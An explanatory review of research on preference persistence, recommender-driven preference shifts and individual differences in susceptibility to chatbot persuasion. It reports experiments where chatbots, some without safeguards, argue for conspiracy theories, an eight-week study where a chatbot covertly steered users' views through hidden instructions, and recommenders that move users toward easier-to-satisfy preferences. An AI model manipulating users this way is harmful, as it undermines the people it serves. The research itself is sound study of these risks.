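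Their explanation is that discounts often coincide with advertising or better shelf space, which may continue after the price has gone back up. This is plausible, and a stockout caused by a storm is less confounded by other influences than a discount is. However, buying bottled water once is a very weak influence on taste. Levine and Seiler mention another study, of an earthquake in Chile that kept two leading beers off the shelves for several weeks. Those brands had lower market shares afterwards, which was interpreted in that study as a change in how people valued them.

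In *Nonparametric Estimation of Demand with Switching Costs*, Kong, Dubé and Daljord (2024) ask how much can be learned without assuming any particular shape for tastes. They define brand loyalty by comparing what a person chooses with what the same person would have chosen after a different last purchase. Only one of these choices can be observed, as with the fraction negatively affected. They prove that choice data alone can never rule out zero loyalty. With additional assumptions, loyalty explains at least 10.8% and at most 72.2% of choices across the groceries they studied, a wide range given that researchers have good records of grocery prices and purchases.

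### Where the record begins

Estimating a model of loyalty requires knowing which brand each person was loyal to when the record began. This is usually unknown, and it is related to the person's tastes, because people who like a brand most are the most likely to be loyal to it already. Economists call this the initial conditions problem.

*State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction* (Simonov, Dubé and colleagues, 2019) examines two common shortcuts. One is to take the first observed loyalty as given, as if it had nothing to do with tastes. This attributes to loyalty some of the persistence that tastes produced, so it overestimates state dependence. The other is to assume that nobody was loyal to anything at the start, which leads to an underestimate. The bias can reach a factor of 2 to 2.5, even in records covering several years. For example, the paper concludes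 that an earlier study by Dubé and colleagues underestimated loyalty by more than half.

Because the shortcuts err in opposite directions, an investigator can use both and treat the two estimates as rough limits. If both estimates are clearly above zero, there is probably some state dependence. To get a single estimate, Simonov and colleagues assume that people have been choosing long enough for their loyalties to settle into a stable pattern by the time the record starts. They can then use the model to calculate how likely each starting loyalty is for someone with given tastes.

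That assumption is reasonable for margarine but would be a poor one for a chatbot released last month, whose users are still forming habits. But the company that runs a new system can record users' choices from the first day, before they develop any loyalty to it. It still won't know what habits they bring from similar products.

### An average effect from four choices

Another approach makes no assumption about how the record begins or how tastes vary. It compares people who made the same choices in a different order. Take these two four-week histories:

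- not X, not X, X, X
- not X, X, not X, X

Suppose we record whether each user chooses X in each of four weeks, and compare users whose histories are "no, no, yes, yes" with users whose histories are "no, yes, no, yes". Because both histories start without X, end with X and contain two X weeks, a person's general liking for X changes the probability of each by the same factor, so it cancels out when we compare how common they are. If past choices had no effect, the two histories would be equally common. If choosing X makes a person more likely to choose it again, the history with two X weeks in a row will be more common. In a standard model of choice, the frequency of that history divided by the frequency of the other equals $e^\beta$, the factor by which choosing X last week multiplies the odds of choosing it this week. If 300 users have the history with two X weeks in a row and 100 have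 the other, the estimated factor is 3.

Aguirregabiria and Carro (2021), in *Identification of Average Marginal Effects in Fixed Effects Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, take the further step from this factor to the average effect on the probability of choosing X. Many economists had thought this impossible with short records, because it seemed to require knowing how tastes are distributed. In the simplest case, writing 1 for a week with X and 0 for a week without it, the average effect is

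$$(e^\beta - 1)\,[P(0,1,0) + P(1,0,1)]$$

The first probability is the share of users who switch to X and straight back, and the second is the share who switch away from X and straight back. If they add up to 10% and the factor is 3, the average effect is 2 × 10%, or 20 percentage points.

The individual effects remain unknown. With a factor of 3, a past choice of X raises the chance of choosing it again from 50% to 75% for someone who is otherwise undecided, but only from 1% to about 3% for someone who dislikes it. Four weeks of choices are too few to tell these people apart reliably. The method also assumes that the factor is the same for everyone and that tastes do not drift, since drifting tastes would also tend to make people choose X in consecutive weeks.

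### People whose changes last longer

The assumption of a common factor is doubtful if people differ in how long an influence lasts. Hoskins, Johnston and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity in the Persistence of Health*, tested this with about 8,500 older Singaporeans who answered a survey nearly every month for up to 53 months. Leaving out factors such as age and season, their model for person $i$ in month $t$ is

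$$y_{it} = \alpha_i + \rho_i\,y_{i,t-1} + \text{error}$$

The constant $\alpha_i$ captures lasting differences in level. The person's persistence, $\rho_i$, is the share of a change that remains after one month. If $\rho_i$ is 0.86, a change of 12 points shrinks to about 10 points after one month and 5.6 after five. If $\rho_i$ is 0.24, the same change shrinks to about 3 points after one month and less than 1 after two.

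For people's ratings of their own health, the study estimated a persistence of 0.86 with a standard model that assumed the same value for everybody, and an average of 0.24 when it estimated each person's persistence separately. Part of the gap arises because the standard model also accounted poorly for lasting differences in level between people. But a model that accounted for them properly and still assumed a single persistence gave an estimate about twice the average of the separate ones.

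Pooling everyone's data in one regression can overstate average persistence, because the preferences of people with high persistence move further from their usual level and so get more weight. If half of a population has a persistence of 0 and the other half 0.8, the average is 0.4, but the pooled estimate is about 0.59, even with a separate constant for each person.

Between 75% and 87% of people showed persistence, depending on whether the outcome was self-rated health, medical spending or visits to a doctor. Personality predicted a person's persistence better than income did. The same problem would arise with preferences, although none of these outcomes is a preference. If a chatbot moves two people by 12 points in a week, they may be in very different positions six months later. Hoskins and colleagues also had to leave out anyone whose answers never varied, because there were no changes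 whose persistence they could measure.

### Partial pooling

Estimates for single people are noisy, because each one rests on little data. Suppose a user alternates between two feeds in random order, with 13 weeks on one and 12 on the other, and their weekly scores scatter by about 10 points for unrelated reasons. The estimated effect then has a standard error of about 4 points. (This design only works if the effect of one week's feed has worn off by the next.)

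Partial pooling reduces the noise by blending each person's own estimate with the average for the population. Hoskins and colleagues use it for persistence, and the same formula applies to individual effects:

$$\tilde\Delta_i = (1 - w_i)\,\hat\Delta_i + w_i\,\mu, \qquad w_i = \frac{s_i^2}{s_i^2 + \tau^2}$$

Here $\hat\Delta_i$ is the person's own estimate, $s_i$ is its standard error, $\mu$ is the average effect, and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true individual effects. The result is closer to the average when the person's own data are noisier or when people are more alike.

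In the running example, where 20 of 1,000 users shift by 12 points, the individual effects average 0.24 points, with a standard deviation of 1.68. Suppose one user's own estimate is 12 points, with a standard error of 4. The weight on the average is 4² ÷ (4² + 1.68²), or 0.85, so the blended estimate is 0.15 × 12 + 0.85 × 0.24, or about 2.0 points.

This is the right answer if effects follow a bell curve. A true effect of 12 points would then be seven standard deviations above the average, which practically never happens, so the high estimate must be mostly noise. A model that allows for a rare type of person who is strongly affected gives a different answer from the same data.

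| Assumption about the individual effects | How common is an effect of 12 points? | Estimate for this user |
|---|---|---|
| They follow a bell curve with mean 0.24 and standard deviation 1.68 | Practically impossible | 2.0 points |
| They are 12 points for 2% of users and zero for the rest | One user in fifty | 7.8 points |

The second estimate comes from weighing two explanations, that the user's true effect is 12 points or that it is zero. This user's own estimate of 12 is about 90 times as likely under the first explanation as under the second. But unaffected users are 49 times as common as affected ones, so the odds that this user is affected are about 90 to 49, a probability of about 65%. Multiplying 65% by 12 points gives 7.8. Nobody has an effect of 7.8 points, so it would be more informative to report the 65%.

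Partial pooling under the bell curve still reduces the typical error across all 1,000 users from 4 points to about 1.5. But its estimates for the twenty affected users average about 2 points, which is 10 too low. If a company set an alarm for blended estimates above 5 points, a user's own estimate would have to be about 32 to trigger it. By contrast, if the company knew about the rare type and flagged everyone more likely than not to belong to it, it would find about 12 of the 20 affected users, along with two or three unaffected ones.

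The data can help indicate which assumption is better. If the effects are as in the running example, about 11 of the 1,000 users' own estimates should be above 12 points, compared with about three if the effects follow the bell curve. But this check assumes that the noise is bell-shaped, and a few users with erratic scores could produce the same excess.

Dubé and colleagues faced the same problem, since they usually had no more than 50 observations per household. Their mixture of bell curves is also a form of partial pooling, but it can pull a household with unusual tastes towards similar households rather than towards the average of all households.

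### Forecasting preferences under a new recommender

Before releasing a new recommender, a company might want to predict how the system would change users' preferences. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues proposed a way to do this with records from recommenders already in use. Their method learns preference dynamics from those records, whereas most earlier simulations used dynamics that researchers had written down in advance. The method has five steps.

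1. Assume how preferences lead to choices. In the standard rule that they use, people are more likely to choose items they value more, but sometimes choose others.
2. Train a neural network to predict each user's next preferences from what they have seen and chosen so far. Nobody can observe these preferences, so the choice rule turns them into a prediction of the next choice, and training improves the match with what users actually chose.
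3. Simulate the future. Starting from a user's real history, predict their preferences, let the new recommender offer a set of items, and draw a choice. Add this choice to the history as if it had happened, and repeat.
4. Do this for every user and combine the forecasts into an overall trend.
5. Measure how far the predicted preferences are from "safe shifts", meaning changes that the designers consider unlikely to do harm.

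They tried two kinds of safe shift. One is no change at all from the user's initial preferences. The other is the change that would occur with a recommender that picks items at random. If $x_t$ is the item that a user chooses under the new recommender, the distance is

$$D = \sum_t E\left[x_t \cdot u_t - x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

Each term compares how much the user values the item with how much they would have valued it if their preferences had changed only in the safe way. For example, if a viewer now values a chess clip at 9 but would have valued it at 4 under random recommendations, that clip adds 5 to the distance. The distance can be large even for a user who is delighted with their feed.

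Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users because they could compare predictions with true preferences only in simulation. The users tended to adopt preferences that the recommender would satisfy more easily. The table shows how much the users valued the items they chose, judged by three sets of preferences. The "short-sighted" recommender maximised immediate engagement, and the "long-term" one maximised engagement over the whole simulation.

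| Recommender | By the preferences they ended up with | By their initial preferences | By their preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for unsafe shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender did best by the usual standard because it moved users towards preferences that were easier to satisfy. Users' choices had slightly negative value when judged by their initial preferences. The penalty prevented most of this but reduced engagement somewhat.

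These figures assume perfect knowledge of the users' preference dynamics. When Carroll and colleagues used the learned model instead, the penalised recommender still ranked above the unpenalised one, but the preference shifts appeared much less harmful than they were. The long-term recommender's estimated value was 1.28 instead of −0.08 when judged by users' initial preferences, and 2.05 instead of −1.09 when judged by their preferences under random recommendations.

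The method forecasts each person's preferences, but the tests provide little evidence of how accurate a single long forecast is. The network predicted a user's preferences one step ahead almost as well as a calculation that used the true dynamics. For longer periods, the published comparison was between the average of many simulated users and the true average. As with the average curves discussed earlier, the averages can match even if many of the individual forecasts are wrong. The simulated users also all followed the same rule, so the experiment did not test whether the method could find a few people who are unusually easy to influence.

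### Models of real users

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor et al., 2025) applies similar ideas to real people, modelling about two million Netflix users in the United States over 35 days, with a catalogue of some 7,000 films and series. The model summarises everything a user has watched as a list of numbers, the user's current preference state, and updates it as they watch more. In the model, the better a title matches this state, the more likely the user is to pick it, and a recommendation from Netflix raises that chance further.

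Netflix tested the model in a five-week experiment that showed some categories of titles more often and others less often, with about a million users in each arm. The model's predictions of which titles viewers would switch to had a correlation of 0.86 with what happened. This is much better evidence than a simulation, but it concerns the choices of large groups. It does not show whether the model's estimate of any one user's preference state was right, or whether recommendations changed that state.

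The model also cannot represent someone who is unusually responsive to recommendations whatever their tastes, because the bonus for a recommendation is the same for every user. It gives two people with identical viewing histories identical preference states. When a user's state moves towards dating shows after they watch one, the show may have changed their taste or merely revealed it. Zielnicki and colleagues acknowledge that they are more interested in modelling how preferences evolve than in separating state dependence from heterogeneity.

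Netflix users who get a recommendation for a title are far more likely to watch it than an average user who does not. An estimated 51.3% of this difference arises because they were already more inclined to watch the title. Another 6.8% is the effect that recommending the title would have on anyone, and the remaining 41.9% arises because Netflix recommends it to people on whom a recommendation has more effect.

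Other researchers measure change in each user's record directly. *MEMOIR* (2026) divides Amazon customers' reviews of electronics and clothing into time periods and compares the categories in one period with those in the next, on a scale from 0 (the same) to 1 (completely different). The average difference was 0.795, and the typical user reviewed only new items in every period. *MEMOIR* concludes from this that preference change is the dominant pattern.

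That conclusion does not follow, because people rarely buy the same headphones twice and a few purchases are a poor sample of anyone's tastes. A shopper who is always equally interested in five categories, and buys one random item per period, will switch categories between purchases 80% of the time. This shopper will score 0.8 on average without any change in preferences. The predictions are not much better evidence of change. The system that *MEMOIR* built to follow changing preferences beat its rivals only for the users with the most and the least drift, and only in how well it ranked items. For the half of users in between, another system did better on every measure.

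A lasting change in behaviour may also come from data the recommender has stored rather than from what the user remembers. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign on a short-video platform that showed randomly chosen users clips of celebrities telling them to go to sleep. Their late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign week, and their overall use remained higher for weeks after the clips stopped.

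A model of individual preference dynamics would probably treat this as a lasting new taste for celebrity videos. Luo and colleagues argue that many users already had the taste, but the recommender had little data on it because it seldom showed them such videos. Once they responded to the clips, the recommender showed them more. In Heckman's terms, the users' urns may have stayed the same while the recommender learned what was in them. The platform's logs fit this explanation, but the experiment randomised only the campaign, not what the recommender learned from it, so some users' tastes may have changed too. A platform could test this by withholding the campaign data from the recommender for a randomly chosen half of the users who saw the clips. If use stayed higher in that half too, at least part of the explanation would have to lie in the users.

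## Susceptibility, exposure and heavy use

People respond differently to the same influence and receive different amounts of it, but models of preference change often apply the same rule to every user. Several recent experiments with chatbots have measured these differences, though nearly all recorded beliefs or attitudes rather than preferences.

### Three people at risk

Suppose a chatbot gently promotes sports betting. Hana believes most of what it tells her but rarely talks to it about sport. Ivan is sceptical but chats with it about football every evening. Jo uses it occasionally and is only a little easier to persuade than Ivan, but he is deep in debt, so even a slightly stronger taste for betting could do him a lot of harm.

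| User | Susceptibility (points per conversation) | Exposure (conversations) | Shift in preference | Vulnerability (harm per point) | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hana | 6 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Ivan | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Jo | 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 20 |

Hana is the most susceptible, Ivan the most exposed and Jo the most vulnerable. Ivan's preference changes the most, but Jo is harmed the most. An experiment that gave each of them one conversation would find the largest change in Hana, and a month-long study of ordinary use would find it in Ivan. Neither would reveal the harm to Jo unless the investigators also asked about debts.

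In the table, a tenth conversation moves a person as much as the first. Under the mere-exposure rule, each conversation moves a person less than the one before, so the table may overstate Ivan's shift.

### How far one conversation moves different people

Costello and colleagues give the most detailed figures on susceptibility, from four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and only those who rated it between 25 and 75 took part. They then had a short text conversation with a chatbot, which was randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory, and rated their belief again.

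In one experiment, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its usual safeguards argued for or against a theory. Belief in the theory rose by an average of 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for it and fell by an average of 12.1 points when the chatbot argued against it. These averages are close, but 16% of people moved at least 40 points towards the chatbot's side when it argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour.

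The scale may explain part of this gap. Someone who starts above 60 cannot rise by 40 points, and someone who starts below 40 cannot fall by 40. The average starting point was 55, so more people probably lacked room to rise than to fall.

A few people moved much further. In another of the experiments, one participant was initially 49% confident that the government uses aircraft trails to control behaviour. Their confidence rose to 99% after the conversation, then fell to 10% after a second conversation in which a chatbot corrected the false claims. In the experiment without safeguards, the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points on average, leaving people less convinced than at the start. Someone who is easy to mislead may therefore also be easy to correct, at least on the same day.

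The experiments had no untreated group, so these figures are before-and-after changes, not individual effects. Costello and colleagues left one out because earlier studies had found almost no change in people who talked to a chatbot about something else. A related experiment in *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) supports that decision. A chatbot argued against conspiracy theories that participants already believed, while a control group had a conversation about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs. Among those who started above the midpoint of the scale, 23.1% ended below it after the debunking conversation and 1.5% after the unrelated one. By the same reasoning as for the fraction negatively affected, the debunking must have moved at least 21.6% of them below the midpoint, apart from sampling error.

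### What the causal forest found

Costello and colleagues pooled their four experiments and fitted a causal forest to find out whose beliefs change most. They used it to estimate a "swing" for each participant, which is the change in belief when the chatbot argues for the theory minus the change when it argues against it. The swing was 17.5 points in the least susceptible quarter of participants and 39.1 points in the most susceptible quarter.

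Attitudes to AI were the strongest personal predictors of the swing. It was 5.4 points larger for each additional standard deviation of trust in AI, and 4.2 points smaller among frequent AI users. More educated people were slightly more resistant. Women moved somewhat more than men, mainly when the chatbot argued against the theory. Age, race, religiosity and politics did not reliably predict the swing.

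Because the swing compares two opposite treatments, it can't show how far a chatbot moves someone from where they would otherwise be. Suppose a chatbot could raise one person's belief by 30 points but not lower it, and could move another person's belief by 15 points either way. Both have a swing of 30, but a chatbot that promotes conspiracy theories could raise the first person's belief by twice as much.

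The size of the gap between the quarters is also uncertain, because Costello and colleagues do not state in the article whether they estimated the quarters on people held out from the forest's training. If the two figures are averages of the forest's own predictions, the true gap could be smaller. But their test for systematic variation was clearly significant, so some of the variation is probably real.

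However, the variation may not come from differences between people, because the forest's data included which chatbot each person had talked to, and the chatbots differed a great deal. The table shows the sum of the average effects in the two directions.

| Chatbot | Rise when arguing for | Fall when arguing against | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | 4.6 | 11.0 | 16 |
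| GPT-4o with its usual safeguards | 11.9 | 12.9 | 25 |
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 41 |

The swings in the table span about the same range as the quarters. Roughly a quarter of participants talked to Grok, Claude or Gemini, so the most movable quarter may consist largely of people who happened to get a more persuasive chatbot. (A fourth recent model, GPT-5.2, mostly refused to promote the theories. The forest left out conversations in which the chatbot did not argue its assigned side, so its figures would differ somewhat from those in the table.) This objection applies less to the result for trust, because it compares each person's trust with that of others in the same experiment.

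### Topic, source and truth

If susceptibility were a general trait, the same people would be the easiest to influence on every topic and by every source. The best test would be to try to persuade the same people on several unrelated topics. The available evidence is less direct, but it suggests that the situation often matters more than any trait researchers have measured.

How much people are influenced clearly depends on the topic. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, the swing was 38.7 points for the theory that the 9/11 attacks were an inside job and 18.3 points for a supposed cover-up at Area 51, an American military base.

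The kind of response also matters. Grok, Claude and Gemini raised and lowered private belief in the theories by about the same amount, but people's willingness to post in support of them fell more than it rose. Across all the models in that experiment, arguing against a theory cut the proportion of people who would share a post supporting it by 24 percentage points. Arguing for a theory raised that proportion by at most 9 points with any model. Someone whose beliefs are easily changed can still be cautious about what they tell others.

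*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on the source. Participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, then discussed five of them with an adviser that argued for an assigned answer. In one experiment, a chatbot was either right four times in a row or wrong four times in a row. It then argued against an answer that the participant had got right and felt sure of. The table shows how often it talked people out of that answer.

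| | Chatbot had been right four times | Chatbot had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| People saw the correct answer after each question | 67% | 21% |
| People did not see the correct answers | 38% | 48% |

The difference in the bottom row could easily be due to chance. People became much more sceptical of a chatbot that was always wrong, but only if something other than the chatbot revealed its mistakes. When people saw the answers and the source had always been right, a hint that just named an answer changed 25% of minds, while a conversation changed 67%. In another experiment, chatbots succeeded 83% of the time and human advisers 65%.

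Jones and colleagues estimate that people who were only 50% confident in their own answer were about as easy to persuade of a false answer as of a true one. At 90% confidence, a chatbot arguing for the truth had an advantage of about 17 percentage points over one arguing for a false answer. This was mainly because people who were confidently right resisted, while people who were confidently wrong gave way almost as often as those who were unsure. People who already know something about a question are therefore harder to mislead, but many people ask chatbots about things they don't know.

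None of this rules out a general trait of susceptibility. Jones and colleagues also gave participants a questionnaire measuring susceptibility to persuasion. In three experiments combined, each additional standard deviation on the questionnaire was associated with a 3.9 percentage point higher chance of being persuaded, though the relationship was weak and inconsistent within single experiments. Someone one standard deviation above average would be about 8 percentage points more likely to be persuaded than someone one standard deviation below, compared with a 42-point difference between a conversation and a hint. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a subject were no harder to persuade about it.

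There is some evidence of lasting differences in how easily people are influenced. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) had 770 Italian adults talk to a chatbot once a week for four weeks and rate how much each conversation had changed their opinion. The measured characteristics of the people, chatbots and conversations explained 17% of the variation in these ratings. Adding a constant for each person raised this to 55%, so some people consistently reported more change than others for reasons that the measured characteristics did not capture. But each person kept the same topic and chatbot throughout, so the study can't show whether people who change their opinion on climate change would also do so on another topic. Some of the consistency may also come from differences in how people use rating scales.

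### Trust and the enjoyment of thinking

Trust in AI is the most consistent predictor of susceptibility in these studies. In an analysis of three experiments with 2,594 people, *Just the Facts* reports that debunking lowered belief by an extra 2.1 points for each step up a seven-point trust scale. It still lowered belief by 10.7 points among people one standard deviation below average in trust. In the study by Carrillo and colleagues, trust strongly predicted reported change of opinion.

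Trust can change, however. In the experiment without safeguards, people's trust in AI rose by about half a point on a seven-point scale after a chatbot argued for a conspiracy theory. If more trusting people are easier to influence, one misleading conversation could make the next more effective.

Findings on thinking style are harder to reconcile. People high in need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking, might be harder to persuade because they examine arguments more closely, or easier to persuade because they take arguments seriously. The studies seem to support both possibilities.

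| Study | Trait | Outcome | What the chatbot argued | People with more of the trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Need for cognition | Whether people switched answers | True and false answers | Switched less often, by 3.9 percentage points per standard deviation |
| Carrillo and colleagues | Need for cognition | People's own rating of how much their opinion changed | No assigned true or false position | Reported more change |
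| *Just the Facts* | Actively open-minded thinking | Measured change in belief | That a conspiracy theory was false | Changed more, by 3.7 points per standard deviation |

One possible explanation is that careful thinkers accept good arguments and reject bad ones. They would then change their views more in *Just the Facts*, where the chatbot usually argued for the truth, and less in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, where it often did not.

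The evidence does not settle this. Jones and colleagues controlled for whether the chatbot argued for the truth, so the association between need for cognition and resistance can't arise merely because some people heard more false arguments. But they report one association for true and false arguments together. If the chatbot argued for the truth half of the time, the 3.9-point reduction could apply equally to both kinds of argument, or need for cognition could have made true arguments 2 points more persuasive and false ones 9.8 points less persuasive. Only the second pattern would fit the explanation. Estimating the association separately for true and false arguments, ideally in a larger sample, could distinguish the two.

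Carrillo and colleagues did not vary the truth of the chatbot's claims, so their study can't be used to test this. The difference in outcome may matter more. Unlike the other studies, theirs measured what they describe as participants' subjective sense of having been influenced. Most people who began with strong convictions kept them over the four weeks, even though many reported that their opinions had changed. People who enjoy thinking may find the same conversation more thought-provoking, or notice small changes in their views that others miss, without being any easier to persuade.

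*Just the Facts* measured a different trait, actively open-minded thinking, which is a willingness to revise one's beliefs when the evidence goes against them. Somebody can enjoy hard puzzles without having this trait. Participants completed the questionnaire 12 days after the conversation, so people who had changed their minds might have described themselves as more open-minded as a result. This is not very likely, since the treated and control groups had similar scores, but the statistical evidence for the association was weak anyway.

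So the three studies may not disagree. They measured different outcomes and traits, which would be enough to explain the results. Whether the claims were true may also have affected the results, but nobody has properly tested this. An experiment could measure both traits beforehand, randomly assign the chatbot to argue for true or false claims, and record changes in belief.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

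All of these experiments guaranteed that people would encounter the persuasive arguments. Velez and colleagues tested what happens when people choose their own topics. They recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use a chatbot platform built for the study. After participants had used the platform normally for four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for another eight weeks.

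In one group, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a ballot measure on the same question, covert persuasion would have changed the vote by an estimated 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

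Low exposure explains some of this difference. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations with the covert group, and 40% of the group never saw a mention. Only 44% received an argument for the intended side, because some mentions did not make one. Velez and colleagues raised exposure partway through by adding an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to the platform.

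The estimated effect on people who received an argument because of the covert instructions was 0.068 standard deviations, still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. One reason may be that the covert conversations said less about basic income. The sentences that named it came to 54 words in a typical covert conversation, compared with 212 in an open one.

Timing probably matters too. Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation as soon as it ended, whereas some people in the covert group had last seen an argument weeks earlier. Among people whose conversations had given the chatbot a chance to make an argument within the previous 24 hours, the covert effect was 0.099. These people differ from the rest in what they talk about, so the comparison is only suggestive. An earlier test on the same platform gives better evidence that the effect fades. Velez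 and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that had hidden instructions either to praise social media or to be balanced. Praise shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations at first, 0.10 three weeks later, and a statistically undetectable 0.03 after about nine weeks.

The study also shows how exposure can change which group seems easiest to influence. The open conversation moved supporters of basic income by 0.42 standard deviations and opponents by 0.22. With covert persuasion, opponents moved more than supporters, by 0.057 compared with 0.022. A likely reason is that arguments for basic income were easier to slip into a conversation. People whose chatbot argued for basic income had an average of 3.0 conversations that mentioned it, compared with 1.8 for people whose chatbot argued against it. The covert estimates are imprecise, so chance could also explain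 the reversal.

### More exposure without more effect

Using the predictions of exposure described earlier, Velez and colleagues found no sign that the covert effect was larger among people who talk about money and jobs more often, even though the chatbot has more chances to make its arguments to them. An increase of one standard deviation in predicted exposure changed the effect by −0.003 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.045 to 0.038. They conclude that the arguments did little to persuade even the people who received them.

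This is weaker evidence than it seems. The covert group had an average of 1.2 conversations with an argument for the intended side, so an effect of 0.034 standard deviations is about 0.028 per conversation. The most exposed third had about 1.1 more such conversations than the least exposed third. If every conversation had the same effect, the thirds would differ by about 0.03 standard deviations. The standard error of that difference is about 0.044, so the experiment would usually not have detected it. The results are compatible both with no benefit from repetition and with an effect that grows in proportion to exposure.

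### Frequent users: resistant or easily moved?

Frequent AI users were harder to persuade in the experiments by Costello and colleagues. Velez and colleagues found that covert persuasion had a larger effect on the people who had used their platform most before the persuasion began.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the two studies measured heavy use differently. Costello and colleagues asked how often people used AI in general, while Velez and colleagues counted how much each person had used the specific chatbot that would later try to persuade them. When Velez and colleagues grouped people by general AI use instead, the effect was largest among moderate users.

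The designs also measure different things. Everyone in the conspiracy experiments had one conversation, so frequent and occasional users could differ only in susceptibility. In the eight-week study, they could also differ in exposure. Suppose a frequent user is half as susceptible as an occasional user but has three times as many persuasive conversations. One assigned conversation will move the frequent user half as far, but two months of ordinary use may move them one and a half times as far. This explanation would be more convincing if Velez and colleagues had found that predicted exposure increased the effect. As just shown, however, their experiment had little chance of detecting that.

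Experience and trust may also have opposite effects on how easily heavy users are influenced. People who use AI every day have had more chances to catch its mistakes, and the experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that seeing mistakes confirmed makes people sceptical. But people who keep returning to one chatbot probably do so partly because they trust it. In the eight-week study, the effect was 0.060 standard deviations among people who trusted the platform and 0.021 among those who didn't, although this difference was far from significant.

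Chance is another possibility, since Velez and colleagues estimated effects in 17 subgroups and could not distinguish most of the differences between them from noise. Neither study randomised how much people used AI, so neither can show that using it makes anyone more or less susceptible.

### Are the effects small and similar?

Some political scientists think differences in susceptibility matter little outside the laboratory. The best-known evidence comes from Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck (2020), who studied political advertising in 59 randomised experiments and concluded that the advertisements had small effects whatever the context, message, sender or receiver. Velez and colleagues point out that their covert effect, 0.05 points on a five-point scale, is comparable to the effect of campaign advertisements on how favourably people see a candidate.

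This view is right that one advertisement or a passing remark by a chatbot moves the average person very little. Similar averages across age groups and parties are weaker evidence that individuals are alike, because every group would have the same small average if each contained the same small share of people who moved a lot.

Small effects also make differences between people hard to detect. In the pooled conspiracy experiments, the swing in the most movable quarter of people was 2.2 times that in the least movable quarter. If the same ratio held for covert persuasion about basic income, and the effects in the two quarters averaged 0.034, they would be about 0.02 and 0.05. The eight-week study would have needed about 30 times as many people to have a good chance of detecting that difference.

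People may therefore differ a good deal in susceptibility and yet all change by similar, small amounts when exposure is low. If a chatbot had long, persuasive conversations with many of its users, the same differences in susceptibility would produce much larger differences in how much people changed. Velez and colleagues doubt that a company could do this unnoticed, because even their restrained chatbot made people slightly more likely to think it was trying to persuade them, and less inclined to keep using it.

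### People who use chatbots heavily

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) found that a small number of ChatGPT users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, they analysed over 3 million conversations for signs of emotional engagement and surveyed more than 4,000 users.

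The same collaboration ran the four-week experiment discussed earlier, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. People who chatted more each day ended up lonelier, socialised less and depended more on the chatbot. The experiment measured feelings and habits, not preferences. The analysis controlled for people's starting levels on these measures, which were by far the best predictor of their final levels. This rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that lonely people use chatbots more and stay lonely.

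It doesn't rule out that people who grew lonelier during the month then turned to the chatbot more. Loneliness and chatbot use may also increase each other.

Participants first answered the questions about emotional dependence after a week of using the chatbot. Any dependence that developed in the first few days would therefore count as part of their starting level, and the analysis would miss it.

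Random assignment doesn't settle the question either. People assigned to an emotionally expressive voice used the chatbot for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for people assigned to text. In an analysis that adjusted for this difference, the voice group ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than the text group. Because of the adjustment, the analysis can't show whether the extra time did harm. Comparing the groups without the adjustment wouldn't isolate the effect of time, because the voice itself may affect loneliness. An increase of about two minutes a day is also too small to reveal much about heavy use.

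Few participants were heavy users in the everyday sense. The experiment asked them to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day, and they averaged 5.3. Even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day. More than 70% of participants had never used a companion chatbot, which is designed to act as a friend or partner. The results may not apply to someone who talks to one for three hours a night.

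The experiment also had no comparison group that didn't use a chatbot. Average loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the four weeks, but holidays or the time of year could explain these changes.

In a newer trial, *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) fixed the amount of use. They had 992 adults ask a chatbot for relationship advice for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. They randomly assigned people to a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations, one that had a summary of the person's answers to a long questionnaire, or one with no personal information. In all three groups, people's views of the chatbot's competence, usefulness and closeness to them changed mainly with repeated use.

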